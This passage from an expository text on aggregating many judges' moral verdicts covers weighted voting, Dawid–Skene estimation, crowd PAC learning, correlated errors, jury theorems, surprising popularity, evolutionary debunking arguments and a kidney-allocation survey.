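These theorems do not rule out majority voting among reliable judges, because they allow constant answers. In the tenure example, if p is above 0.707 and the candidate is good at both teaching and research, the majority of a large group of judges will almost always approve the teaching, the research and the tenure. These three results are consistent and nearly constant. Similarly, the casewise majority can recover a conjunction if most judges are right on each case.

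The part-by-part vote avoids the theorems differently, because it doesn't decide each case from the verdicts on that case alone. With Alice, Bob and Charlie, the vote on x2 is the same as the vote on (1, 0, 1), and the vote on x3 is the same as the vote on (1, 1, 0). The judges accept both by two to one, so the group's rule also accepts (1, 0, 0), even though they reject that case by two to one.

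## Judges of unequal reliability

The pooled fit, the casewise majority and the part-by-part vote all count every judge equally. If some judges are more accurate, a learner can usually do better by giving their verdicts more weight. But it first has to find out how accurate each judge is, and in ethics there is no list of correct answers to check the verdicts against.

### Weights for judges of known accuracy

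Suppose each judge has a known probability p of being right on any case, independently of the others, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct. The best guess is then the answer that makes the observed verdicts more probable. Each judge who gives that answer contributes a factor of p to the probability, and each judge who gives the other answer contributes 1 − p. Dividing the result for yes by the result for no leaves a factor of p/(1 − p) for every yes and the inverse for every no. Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted vote, in which each judge's weight is

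ln(p/(1 − p)).

An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a lay judge who is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62. The expert outweighs three agreeing lay judges, whose weights add up to 1.86, but not four, whose weights add up to 2.48. When the expert disagrees with all three, the expert is right 58% of the time, but this falls to 43% when there are four. A judge who tosses a coin has a weight of zero. A judge who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their yes counts as evidence for no.

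With this expert and four lay judges, the weighted vote is right 90.4% of the time, barely more often than the expert alone. An equal vote among the five is right only 84% of the time. The weights help here mainly by stopping the lay judges from outvoting the expert too easily.

The pooled fit can use the same weights. If judges' errors are random flips, the most probable rule is the one whose conflicting verdicts have the smallest total weight, so a conflict with the expert counts against a rule about three and a half times as much as a conflict with a lay judge.

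A single accuracy figure is much less informative about a judge who applies a distorted rule than about one who errs at random. Suppose the correct rule is "x1 and x2", all eight cases are equally likely, and an expert also requires x3. The expert is right on 87.5% of cases, which gives a log-odds weight of 1.95, enough to overrule three lay judges who are each right 65% of the time. But the expert is always wrong on (1, 1, 0), so the weighted vote is always wrong there too, whereas a majority vote of the three lay judges would be right 72% of the time.

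### When only the ranking is known

Sometimes a learner can rank judges by accuracy but doesn't know how much their accuracies differ. For this case, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, in *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy*, calculate for each of the two answers how much more probable the other could be under any accuracies consistent with the ranking. They choose the answer for which this maximum is smaller. The maximum occurs when the judges down to some rank are almost perfect and the rest answer at random.

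This leads to a simple rule in which we count the votes in order, from the best judge to the worst, and the answer that reaches the larger lead at any point in the count wins. If the top three of seven judges say yes and the other four say no, yes leads by at most three and no by at most one, so the group's answer is yes despite a majority for no. But if one expert says yes and three lay judges say no, the answer is no. The log-odds weights favoured the expert in that case, but a ranking doesn't show how much more reliable the expert is.

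Knowing the judges' exact accuracies may add little to knowing their ranking if the judges are fairly similar. Halpern and colleagues simulated ten judges with accuracies drawn at random between 50% and 70%. The best possible rule with known accuracies was right 76.7% of the time, and their rule, which used only the ranking, was right 76.1% of the time. A plain majority vote, with ties decided against the least accurate judge, was right 74.6% of the time.

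The ranking made more difference with real polls from the 2016 US presidential election, ranked from newest to oldest. The task was to predict, state by state, whether Clinton's vote would exceed a threshold. With all the polls included, the ranking rule was right 83% of the time, compared with 75% for the majority and 78% for the latest poll alone. When the researchers dropped polls from before October, accuracy rose to 88% for the majority and 86% for the ranking rule, so ranking no longer helped once the weakest sources were removed.

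### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate judges' error rates without knowing any correct answers. They applied the method to patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different things.

The information comes from how often the judges agree with one another. Two independent judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and they agree on a fraction a₁₂ of cases, then

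2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Three judges give three such equations, which is enough to find three accuracies:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the first of three judges agrees with each of the other two on 62% of cases, and those two agree with each other on 54.5%. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.24 × 0.24 / 0.09 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the first judge's accuracy, p₁, is 90%. The same calculation gives 65% for each of the others.

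The square root could also be negative. Accuracies of 10%, 35% and 35% would produce the same agreement, so the learner must assume that the judges are mostly better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies" if too many judges are adversarial.

Real data rarely satisfy such equations exactly, and judges may see different cases. Dawid and Skene therefore use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the judges:

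1. Start with a provisional answer to each case, such as the majority verdict.
2. Treat these answers as correct, and work out how often each judge says yes when the answer is yes and how often when it is no. Also estimate what share of all cases deserve a yes.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each case deserves a yes.
4. Return to step 2, counting each case partly as a yes and partly as a no, in proportion to its probability. Stop when the estimates settle.

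Here is the result for one expert at 90% and two lay judges at 65%, with a very large number of cases, half of which deserve a yes:

| Pass | Estimated accuracy of the expert | Estimated accuracy of each lay judge | Probability that the expert is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 77% | 33% |
| 2 | 82% | 72% | 42% |
| 3 | 82% | 70% | 46% |
| 5 | 82% | 68% | 50% |
| final | 90% | 65% | 72% |

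The first pass measures each judge's agreement with the majority. This overrates the lay judges, because two who make the same mistake form a majority, and the expert gets no credit for being right. Later passes correct this, but Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and here it takes dozens more passes to get close to the final row.

The method uses separate rates for yes and no because many judges lean one way. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of cases deserve a yes. Three judges accept 75%, 65% and 90% of the cases that deserve it, and 40%, 30% and 20% of those that don't. If the first two say yes and the third says no, the probability that the case deserves a yes is 11%. It would still be only 34% if yes and no were equally common, because the first two judges accept too readily. A judge who says yes to 90% of cases, regardless of the right answer, has no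 influence.

EM can also settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, avoid this by dividing the judges into three groups and averaging the verdicts within each. They estimate the groups' accuracies from how these averages vary together, much as in the calculation for three judges. They then estimate each judge's error rates by comparing the judge with another group. From this starting point, even one round of EM comes within a logarithmic factor of the best accuracy that any method can guarantee. The method works even if some judges are worse than chance, as long as each group is on average more likely to give the right answer than any wrong one.

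### Agreement is not accuracy

All of this depends on judges making their errors independently. Suppose the two lay judges hold the same distorted rule, so they always agree with each other, and each still agrees with the expert on 62% of cases. The formula then estimates the lay judges' accuracy at 100% and the expert's at 62%, because an expert who disagrees with a group's shared error produces the same agreement rates as a bad judge.

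Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for correct labels. Two judges who always give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions agree perfectly. To show that high agreement isn't necessary, they used crowdsourced labels and Dawid and Skene's model to identify the meanings of 45 words in context. The model was highly confident about most instances, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. That confidence is justified only to the extent that judges err independently, as the model assumes.

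Commercial annotation often treats the majority label as correct. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, predict which workers will disagree with the majority on an image and cancel those assignments in advance. In simulations on real annotation records, this removed over 35% of repeat judgments and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The saving is real if the majority is right, but in the example with one expert and two independent lay judges, the expert is right 72% of the time when outvoted. A policy that cancelled those verdicts would still match the majority label every time. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that dissenting answers may carry useful information, but they measure only whether judgments are redundant, not whether they are correct.

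### Finding good judges while learning the rule

The methods above estimate the right answers to a list of cases. A learner that wants a general rule can save verdicts by looking for reliable judges at the same time. Heinecke and Reyzin assume that each judge flips correct verdicts at a personal, unknown rate. The pooled fit already works under this assumption, but the number of verdicts it needs is of order

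d·log(1/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²),

where d is the VC dimension of the rule class and η is the judges' average error rate. If η is 40%, the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is 25. For a judge with an error rate of 10%, it is only 1.6. Their algorithm therefore tries to get most of its verdicts from good judges:

- Many judges vote on a small set of cases, so that the majority is very probably right on all of them.
- The learner uses these cases as a test and looks for the judge with the fewest errors.
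- That judge gives verdicts on many new cases, and the learner chooses the rule with the fewest conflicts.

The search only has to find a judge whose error rate is at most halfway between the best judge's and 50%. If the best judge errs 10% of the time, that means at most 30%, and the factor is about 6 instead of 25. The test itself takes many verdicts. With an average error rate of 40%, the bound requires about 415 on each of 100 test cases for 95% confidence. But that number doesn't rise as ε shrinks, so the search is worthwhile when the final rule has to be very accurate. The learner can also divide the work among several good judges.

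Relying on one good judge makes sense only if the judge's errors are random flips, which average out over many cases. If the best judge holds a distorted rule, the learner will learn that rule.

*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that some share α of the judges are perfect and the rest may do anything, including conspire. If α is above one half, the pooled fit finds the correct rule in principle, but computing it may be infeasible. The learner could also take a majority vote on every training case and give the results to a fast method such as the elimination algorithm. But with more cases, each case needs more verdicts if every majority is to be right. If 70% of judges are perfect, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 95 verdicts per case for 100 cases and 153 per case for 10,000.

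Their solution is to alternate between labeling and learning, so that many judges vote on a case only where it matters. The learner first fits a rough rule to a small, carefully labeled sample. It then goes through a large number of new cases, asking random judges about each one in turn, and drops a case as soon as the majority so far agrees with the rough rule. If 70% of judges are perfect, a case that the rough rule gets right needs at most 2.5 verdicts on average, and a case that it gets wrong is kept with a probability of at least 4/7. The learner asks many judges only about the cases it kept and a small random sample, then trains a second rule on a mixture in which half the cases are the first rule's mistakes. A third rule learns from cases where the first two disagree, and the final answer is a majority vote of the three.

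If each rule has an error of at most 5% on its own mix of cases, the combined error is at most about 0.7%. For small ε, the total number of verdicts is within a constant factor of the number a single perfect judge would have to give, and no judge has to answer more than one question. But the majority of three conjunctions may not be a conjunction, so this method approximates the correct rule but may not recover it.

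### When fewer than half the judges are reliable

If the share of perfect judges falls below half, the verdicts alone may not identify the correct rule. For example, if 40% of judges are perfect and another 40% all follow the same wrong rule, the learner can't tell from their answers which group is right. Awasthi and colleagues therefore give the learner a few answers from someone known to be always correct.

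The learner doesn't need trusted answers for every case. If 40% of judges are perfect, any majority above 60% must include a perfect judge, so it must be right. The learner asks for a trusted answer only when the judges are more evenly divided, and then drops everyone who got that case wrong. Raising the cutoff to 80% leaves a margin, and each trusted answer then removes at least a fifth of the remaining judges. Perfect judges are never dropped, so their share grows until they dominate. If α is the initial share of perfect judges, the algorithm needs at most 2/α trusted answers, and one can be enough if α is just below one half. The total number of verdicts is roughly 1/α times the number a single perfect judge would need to give, as long as the allowed error ε is small enough.

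*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) extends this to good judges who sometimes err. A share α of the judges are good, meaning each errs on any case with probability at most η, and the rest may be adversarial. Even if every adversary gives the same wrong answer and some good judges err, a wrong majority can't be larger than 1 − (1 − η)α. With 20% good judges who err 1% of the time, the limit is 80.2%, so the learner can trust any larger majority and test the judges on the other cases. Adversaries can agree with the good judges, which does no harm, or oppose them and risk exclusion. For a fixed α, neither the number of trusted answers nor the number of verdicts per case grows with the sample. But the theorem requires η to be below α/16, so if 20% of judges are good, they must err less than 1.25% of the time.

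A learner may be able to find the good judges even when none is perfect and there are no trusted answers. Awasthi and colleagues suppose that more than half the judges have rules within ε of the correct one and the others have rules at least 4ε away. Two good judges then disagree on at most 2ε of cases, and a good and a bad judge on at least 3ε, so the learner can group judges by how often they disagree. If ε is 5%, these limits are 10% and 15%. Each judge answers on the order of log(n/δ)/ε questions on average, where n is the number of judges. This method fits Zhang and Conitzer's distorted copies well, but it identifies only the good judges, not the correct rule. The good judges could all hold the same slightly wrong rule, and grouping them would not reveal the correct one.

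### What could count as a trusted answer in ethics

When annotators label photographs, a specialist or a closer look can provide a trusted answer. The moral equivalent might be a case on which almost everyone agrees, such as giving the kidney to the patient favored by every feature. But if all the judges answer such easy cases correctly, those cases can't be used to distinguish more reliable judges from less reliable ones. The algorithms need trusted answers on cases that divide the judges, and in ethics those are the cases where people are least likely to accept anyone's answer as correct.

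Some questions behind a moral verdict have checkable answers. A hospital could test whether judges know how drinking affects a transplant's chance of success, and give more weight to those who do. But two judges with the same medical knowledge may still disagree about how much past drinking should matter. The hospital could also declare its ethics committee's rulings correct. The algorithms would then work as designed, but they would recover the committee's standard, which is the correct rule only if the committee is right.

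Consistency is easier to test than accuracy. If a judge's verdict on a case changes with an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the questions, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Passing such a test is only weak evidence that a judge is reliable, since a judge can apply a distorted rule consistently.

Philosophers who study ethics are obvious candidates for extra weight. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested the consistency of professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics by giving them hypothetical scenarios in different orders. The scenarios concerned whether harm as a side effect is more acceptable than harm as a means, whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, and whether bad luck can make someone more blameworthy. The order shifted the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also substantially affected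 which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so a part-by-part vote would not avoid order effects by asking experts for their principles directly.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions under which expertise would help. They used versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means killing one, and a choice between health programmes described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. Philosophers were as susceptible to the order and wording of the scenarios as other academics were. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider different versions of the scenario did not reduce the effects, and philosophers who reported expertise on these issues were no less susceptible.

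Defenders of philosophical expertise had predicted that training would protect against such influences. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, describes this "expertise defence" and reports that later studies confirmed the order effects. Horvath and Wiegmann, who wrote the post, tested five biases and found that expert ethicists showed some of them but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

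Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, say the expertise defence must show that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less subject to irrelevant influences. Equal order effects in philosophers and laypeople count against the second part, but they don't prove that the two groups are equally accurate. If reordering the questions lowered philosophers' accuracy from 90% to 80% and laypeople's from 60% to 50%, the effects would be equal, but philosophers would still be much better judges. Nobody can tell whether this is so without knowing the correct answers.

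A mistaken weight can lower a group's accuracy as much as a correct one raises it. For the expert and four lay judges at the start of this section, weighting raised the group's accuracy from 84% to 90%. If the supposed expert is no better than the lay judges, the same weights lower it from 76% to 70%. Weighting helps only if the expert's true accuracy is above about 78%, and the experiments on philosophers don't provide a figure for that accuracy.

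## Errors that most judges share

Weights help only if some judges get right what others get wrong. In Zhang and Conitzer's extreme example, all the judges hold the same wrong rule, so weighting them cannot help. Suppose all the judges swap drinking and general health, applying to each what the correct rule requires of the other. If the correct rule is "x1 and x2", they all use "x1 and x3". They all reject (1, 1, 0), which they should accept, and accept (1, 0, 1), which they should reject.

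The conditions of both of Zhang and Conitzer's general theorems fail for such judges. The other methods do no better. A vote on conditions unanimously selects x1 and x3, and Dawid and Skene's method, which infers accuracy from agreement, rates every judge 100% accurate. The spread β is zero, as it is when judges make no errors.

A learner that knew about the mix-up could undo it by learning "x1 and x3" from one judge and swapping the conditions back. This works because no two correct rules lead judges to the same rule. Other shared errors destroy the information needed to identify the correct rule. If every judge forgets x3 whenever the correct rule contains it, then judges use x1 whether the correct rule is x1 or "x1 and x3", and even a learner that knows exactly how judges err cannot tell which is correct.

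### Two correct rules, one set of verdicts

In Zhang and Conitzer's model, the correct rule affects the verdicts only through the mix of rules that the judges hold. Different correct rules can lead to the same mix if the judges err in different ways:

- The correct rule is x1, and 70% of judges add x3.
- The correct rule is "x1 and x3", and 30% of judges forget x3.

In both situations, 70% of judges use "x1 and x3" and 30% use x1, so any set of verdicts is equally probable in both. A learner's probability of choosing x1 is therefore the same in both situations, and so is its probability of choosing "x1 and x3". These two probabilities add to at most one, so no learner can be right more than half the time in both situations, however many judges it learns from.

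Only an assumption about the judges can determine which rule is correct. If most judges are right on every case, the correct rule is "x1 and x3", but if judges never forget a condition, it is x1. The weaker assumption that most judges are right on most cases rules out a population that gets nearly every case wrong, but it can't distinguish these two rules. They differ on only two of the eight cases, so most judges are right on at least six cases whichever rule is correct.

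Asking experts for probabilities instead of yes or no does not remove the problem. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) considers n equally good experts whose evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. The learner sees their forecasts but doesn't know what kind of evidence produced them. For any way of combining the forecasts, there is a situation in which its expected squared error exceeds that of someone who does know by at least

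1/4 − 3√(log n / n).

With enough experts, no method can guarantee a noticeably lower squared error than the 1/4 a forecaster gets by ignoring them all and always saying 50%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann report an argument that systematic error cannot last, because judges who discover that they are usually wrong can reverse all their verdicts. But they have to discover it first, and in ethics no one tells them which verdicts were correct. Reversal also helps only judges who are wrong most of the time. Judges who all add the same unnecessary condition to the rule are right on most cases, and would do worse if they reversed everything.

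### What correlated judges are worth

Usually judges share some of their errors and not others. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If v is the variance of one judge's errors, the share of wrong verdicts among m judges has variance

(v/m)·(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With independent judges this would be v/m. The m correlated judges therefore vary as much as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ:

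| Judges | Worth if ρ = 0.01 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| upper limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit of 1/ρ for experts who state probabilities.

A correlation of 0.1 between judges' errors is easy to overlook. If two judges are each right 60% of the time, they are both wrong on 16% of cases when their errors are independent and on 18.4% when the correlation is 0.1.

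The formula describes how much the share of wrong verdicts varies, which is not the same as how often the majority is wrong. Suppose a very large number of judges decide each case independently, but some cases are harder than others, so that their errors are correlated across cases. In both rows below, judges are right 60% of the time on average and ρ is 0.1:

| Harder cases | Easier cases | Cases on which the majority is right |
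|---|---|---|
| 79% of cases, judges right 52% of the time | 21% of cases, judges right 90% of the time | all |
| 66% of cases, judges right 49% of the time | 34% of cases, judges right 82% of the time | 34% |

What decides the result is whether the difficulty that judges share pushes their accuracy below one half.

Researchers have measured such correlations among language models, which developers often use in panels to grade the output of other models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second sentence related to the first. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models like them could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had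 been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the models by accuracy or using Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of this gap, even when Kohli gave these methods the correct answers. Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer, so the study could not have detected errors that most of them shared.

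### Jury theorems without independence

Condorcet's conclusion still holds under some kinds of dependence between voters. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2017) credits Ladha with showing in 1992 that the majority of a large group is still almost certainly right if the average covariance between voters is small enough, and extends the result to many other voting rules. The average covariance has to shrink towards zero as the group grows, which happens if, for example, each judge talks to only a few others. If every judge's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of 20 acquaintances and none with anyone else's, 10,000 judges are equivalent to about 900 independent ones, and 20,000 to about 1,800.

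If ρ stays fixed, there is still a guarantee, but it depends heavily on the judges' accuracy. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, the majority vote of a very large group with ρ = 0.1 is right at least 85% of the time if each judge is right 80% of the time. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the guarantee drops to 29%. Kaniovski (2008) finds that adding members to a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make it less reliable until it reaches a certain size.

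A common source of opinion is more damaging than a network of acquaintances. Suppose each judge copies an opinion leader with probability r and otherwise judges independently, with accuracy p. When the leader is wrong, a judge is right with probability (1 − r)p, so the majority of a large group can overrule the leader only if r is below 1 − 1/(2p). For judges who are right 60% of the time, this limit is one in six. Pivato also describes a 2004 result by Dietrich and List that if all voters rely on the same few sources, even the largest crowd is no more reliable than those sources together. For example, the majority of three independent sources that are each right 70% of the time is correct 78% of the time, and a million judges who rely on them cannot do better.

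One way to restore independence is to hold the common causes of jurors' votes fixed. Across trials, votes are correlated because jurors in the same trial see the same evidence, such as a misleading video. But among trials with that video, one juror's vote may give no further information about another's. Dietrich and Spiekermann object that fixing the evidence undermines the assumption of competence, that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. In their example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security recording. Jurors who are usually right will mostly be wrong in that trial, and a larger jury will be wrong more reliably. It is plausible that jurors are right more often than not over all trials, but not in every trial regardless of the evidence. So independence is plausible when the common causes are fixed and competence when they vary, but the jury theorem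 needs both under the same conditions.

This objection applies directly to Zhang and Conitzer's theorems. The judges in these theorems draw their rules independently, which is plausible only if ν, the way people err, already includes whatever the judges have in common, such as a shared upbringing. But if it does, there is much less reason to expect most judges to be right on every case, or the correct rule to fit best.

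In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann weaken the competence condition. They require only that a judge's accuracy be 0.5 + ε at least as often as it is 0.5 − ε, for every positive ε, so misleading circumstances can occur but can't be more common than favourable ones. They conclude that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". As the group grows, its reliability rises towards the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. If judges are right 70% of the time on four fifths of cases and 30% of the time on the rest, a single judge is right 62% of the time and the majority of a very large group is right 80% of the time. This helps someone who needs a single answer, but a learner that has to recover a whole rule will still get the misleading fifth of the cases wrong.

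### Asking people what others will say

Judges may know something about how judges err that can't be learned from their verdicts. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people to answer a yes-or-no question and predict how many others will say yes. They choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

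Most people in one study wrongly answered yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expected almost everyone to agree. Those who answered no expected to be in the minority. The average predicted share of yes votes was therefore very high, and because the actual share was lower, the method correctly chose no. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have helped, because both sides were about equally confident.

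Prelec and colleagues explain the method with a model of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. People know how many would say yes if the right answer were yes, and how many if it were no, but not which it is. For Philadelphia, these shares are 95% and 67%. For Columbia, they are 67% and 17%. Each person combines their own opinion with background odds that everyone shares, and predicts a share somewhere in between:

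| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The votes and confidences are identical for the two questions, so no method that uses only votes and confidences can get both right. The predictions distinguish the questions because they contain information about how people would have voted had the truth been different.

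Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and artwork prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. It was especially useful for expensive art. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals valued it that high only 10% of the time, because they all relied on the shared knowledge that expensive works are rare. In effect, the method lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

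None of these items was a moral question, and no test on moral questions seems to have followed. *Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists the morality of abortion among the topics the method could cover, since it doesn't require anyone to learn the right answer later. The post also warns that paying people for good predictions gives them an incentive to coordinate on a standard answer, whether or not it is true.

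A more basic difficulty, which Stuart Armstrong (2017) explains in *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?*, is that the method works only if more people believe a claim when it is true than would if it were false. If upbringing alone determines people's moral opinions, the same number would accept a case whatever the correct rule was. If 30% of judges accept (1, 1, 0) and the judges predict on average that 20% will, the method accepts the case, although the judges may only have underestimated the size of a minority. One reader of Armstrong's post asks how the method would handle whether homeopathy cures cancer, where believers know they are outnumbered and others may not know how many believers there are.

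Armstrong suggests that in practice, asking a question such as whether killing is wrong means asking what widely shared moral criteria imply. Surprising popularity could still help answer that. If nearly all judges want the kidney to go where it will do the most good, but only a few know how past drinking affects a transplant, those few may also know that most people get it wrong. Surprising popularity could then correct a mistake in applying the shared standard, but not a mistake in the standard itself.

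### Looking for the error from outside

A programmer may have independent reasons to suspect a particular bias. Suppose every judge requires x2, and the programmer thinks this reflects a stigma against drinkers. The judges could compare two patients with the same chance of a successful transplant, one with liver damage from drinking and the other with liver damage from an inherited disease. If they favour the second patient, something other than the medical outlook is influencing them, probably blame. This doesn't settle whether blame should count. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of the research, points out that calling a factor morally irrelevant is itself part of a moral theory. Few theories give any weight to the order of the questions, so order effects are clearly errors, but many give weight to blame. If the programmer deletes x2, the rule then rests on the programmer's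 moral argument instead of the judges' verdicts. A trusted answer to (1, 1, 0) could replace that argument, if one were available.

Judges from other cultures may not share the bias. Suppose the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.1 if they come from the same culture and 0.02 if they come from different ones. Any number of judges from one culture is then worth at most ten independent judges, but judges from five cultures can be worth nearly 28. Adding more cultures raises the limit toward 50, but no higher, because some errors are common to all cultures.

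Judges from outside a group can contribute different errors, but they may also make more of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading language models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and smaller, less accurate ones. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the majority vote of three leading models alone was still more accurate than that of the mixed panel, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%.

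Comparing verdicts across cultures or periods can show that some judges are wrong, assuming they are all trying to apply the same standard, but it cannot show which ones. A learner trained on the verdicts of Athenian citizens in Aristotle's time would have produced a rule that permits slavery, and adding more citizens would only have confirmed it. Later judges reject that rule almost unanimously, but concluding that they are right requires an argument about slavery, not just the disagreement between the two groups. It is also impossible to survey the people who will one day find fault with present-day verdicts.

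### Evolution and upbringing

All human judges share an evolutionary history. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. People who saw reason to stay alive and look after their children left more descendants. This would explain why nearly everyone sees reason to do these things, whether or not the judgments are true. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Such people would broadly agree on that duty if surveyed.

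Street's argument is a dilemma for realists, who believe that truths about value hold independently of what anyone values. If natural selection had no connection with these truths, it would have led people to them only by an extraordinary coincidence. A realist could reply that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truths, but this is a scientific hypothesis, and Street argues that it explains less than the simpler hypothesis that certain values made people act in ways that helped them reproduce. Upbringing raises a similar worry, since parents and schools pass on their society's values whether or not those values are correct. Comparing cultures can reveal some of these errors, but it can't reveal a bias that evolution has given to everyone.

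The best-known reply accepts the evolutionary story but denies that the match would be a coincidence. Enoch (2010), in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism*, starts from the premise that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, selection led people roughly towards the truth by leading them to value what helps them survive, even though the truth played no part in the process. Critics object that Enoch's premise is one of the judgments in doubt. Vavova (2014) answers in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that the sceptic needs moral premises too. Showing that evolution has led people away from the moral truth requires some idea of what that truth is, and someone who has set aside every moral belief has no such idea.

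Enoch's premise is an assumption about how judges err, which a learner can't infer from their verdicts. It is also very general, so it may justify some trust in the judgment that saving lives matters, but it is little help in deciding whether a younger patient should have priority over a healthier one. Street's argument is no more specific. It gives a reason to doubt the judges, but a learner can't use it to correct any verdict because it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong or in which direction.

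Street herself concludes that realism is false and that truths about value depend on what people value. A correct rule could still exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems can work with a moral standard that a society has constructed, provided that the standard exists before the vote. If people's values help determine the moral truth, evolution could hardly have led everyone away from it altogether. But most judges could still make the same mistake in applying those values to a particular pair of patients.

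## What tests with human moral judgments show

Since nobody can observe the correct rule, studies of real moral judgments measure agreement instead, for example between a learned rule and people's answers, or between one person's answers on different days. Most tests of language models also measure agreement. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compare the models' judgments with a reference such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. They object that reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer to compare with.

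Agreement can still show whether real judges resemble those in Zhang and Conitzer's model, who each apply their own simple rule without error.

### A ranking of eight kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues let members of the public choose the features for their kidney survey. They asked 100 people to name four attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came first, with 80 people saying a policy ought to consider it and 10 saying it ought not to, followed by health behaviour such as drinking (53 and 5), general health (44 and 9) and having dependents (18 and 5). The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

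With two values for each of the top three attributes, there are eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Each of the 289 participants in the main survey judged all 28. Freedman and colleagues did not model anyone individually. They fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 pooled answers. This model gives each patient i a score p_i, and the probability that a random participant chooses i over j is

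p_i / (p_i + p_j).

| Patient | How often participants chose this patient | Score | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 | 0 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 | 2 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 | 3 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 | 4 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 | 5 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 | 6 |
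| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 | 7 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 | 9 |

Everyone judged every pair, so the scores rank the patients by how often participants chose them, and the method amounts to a Borda count. The last column illustrates how simple the group's ranking is. A weighted sum that deducts four points for being 70, three for heavy drinking and two for past cancer puts the patients in the same order.

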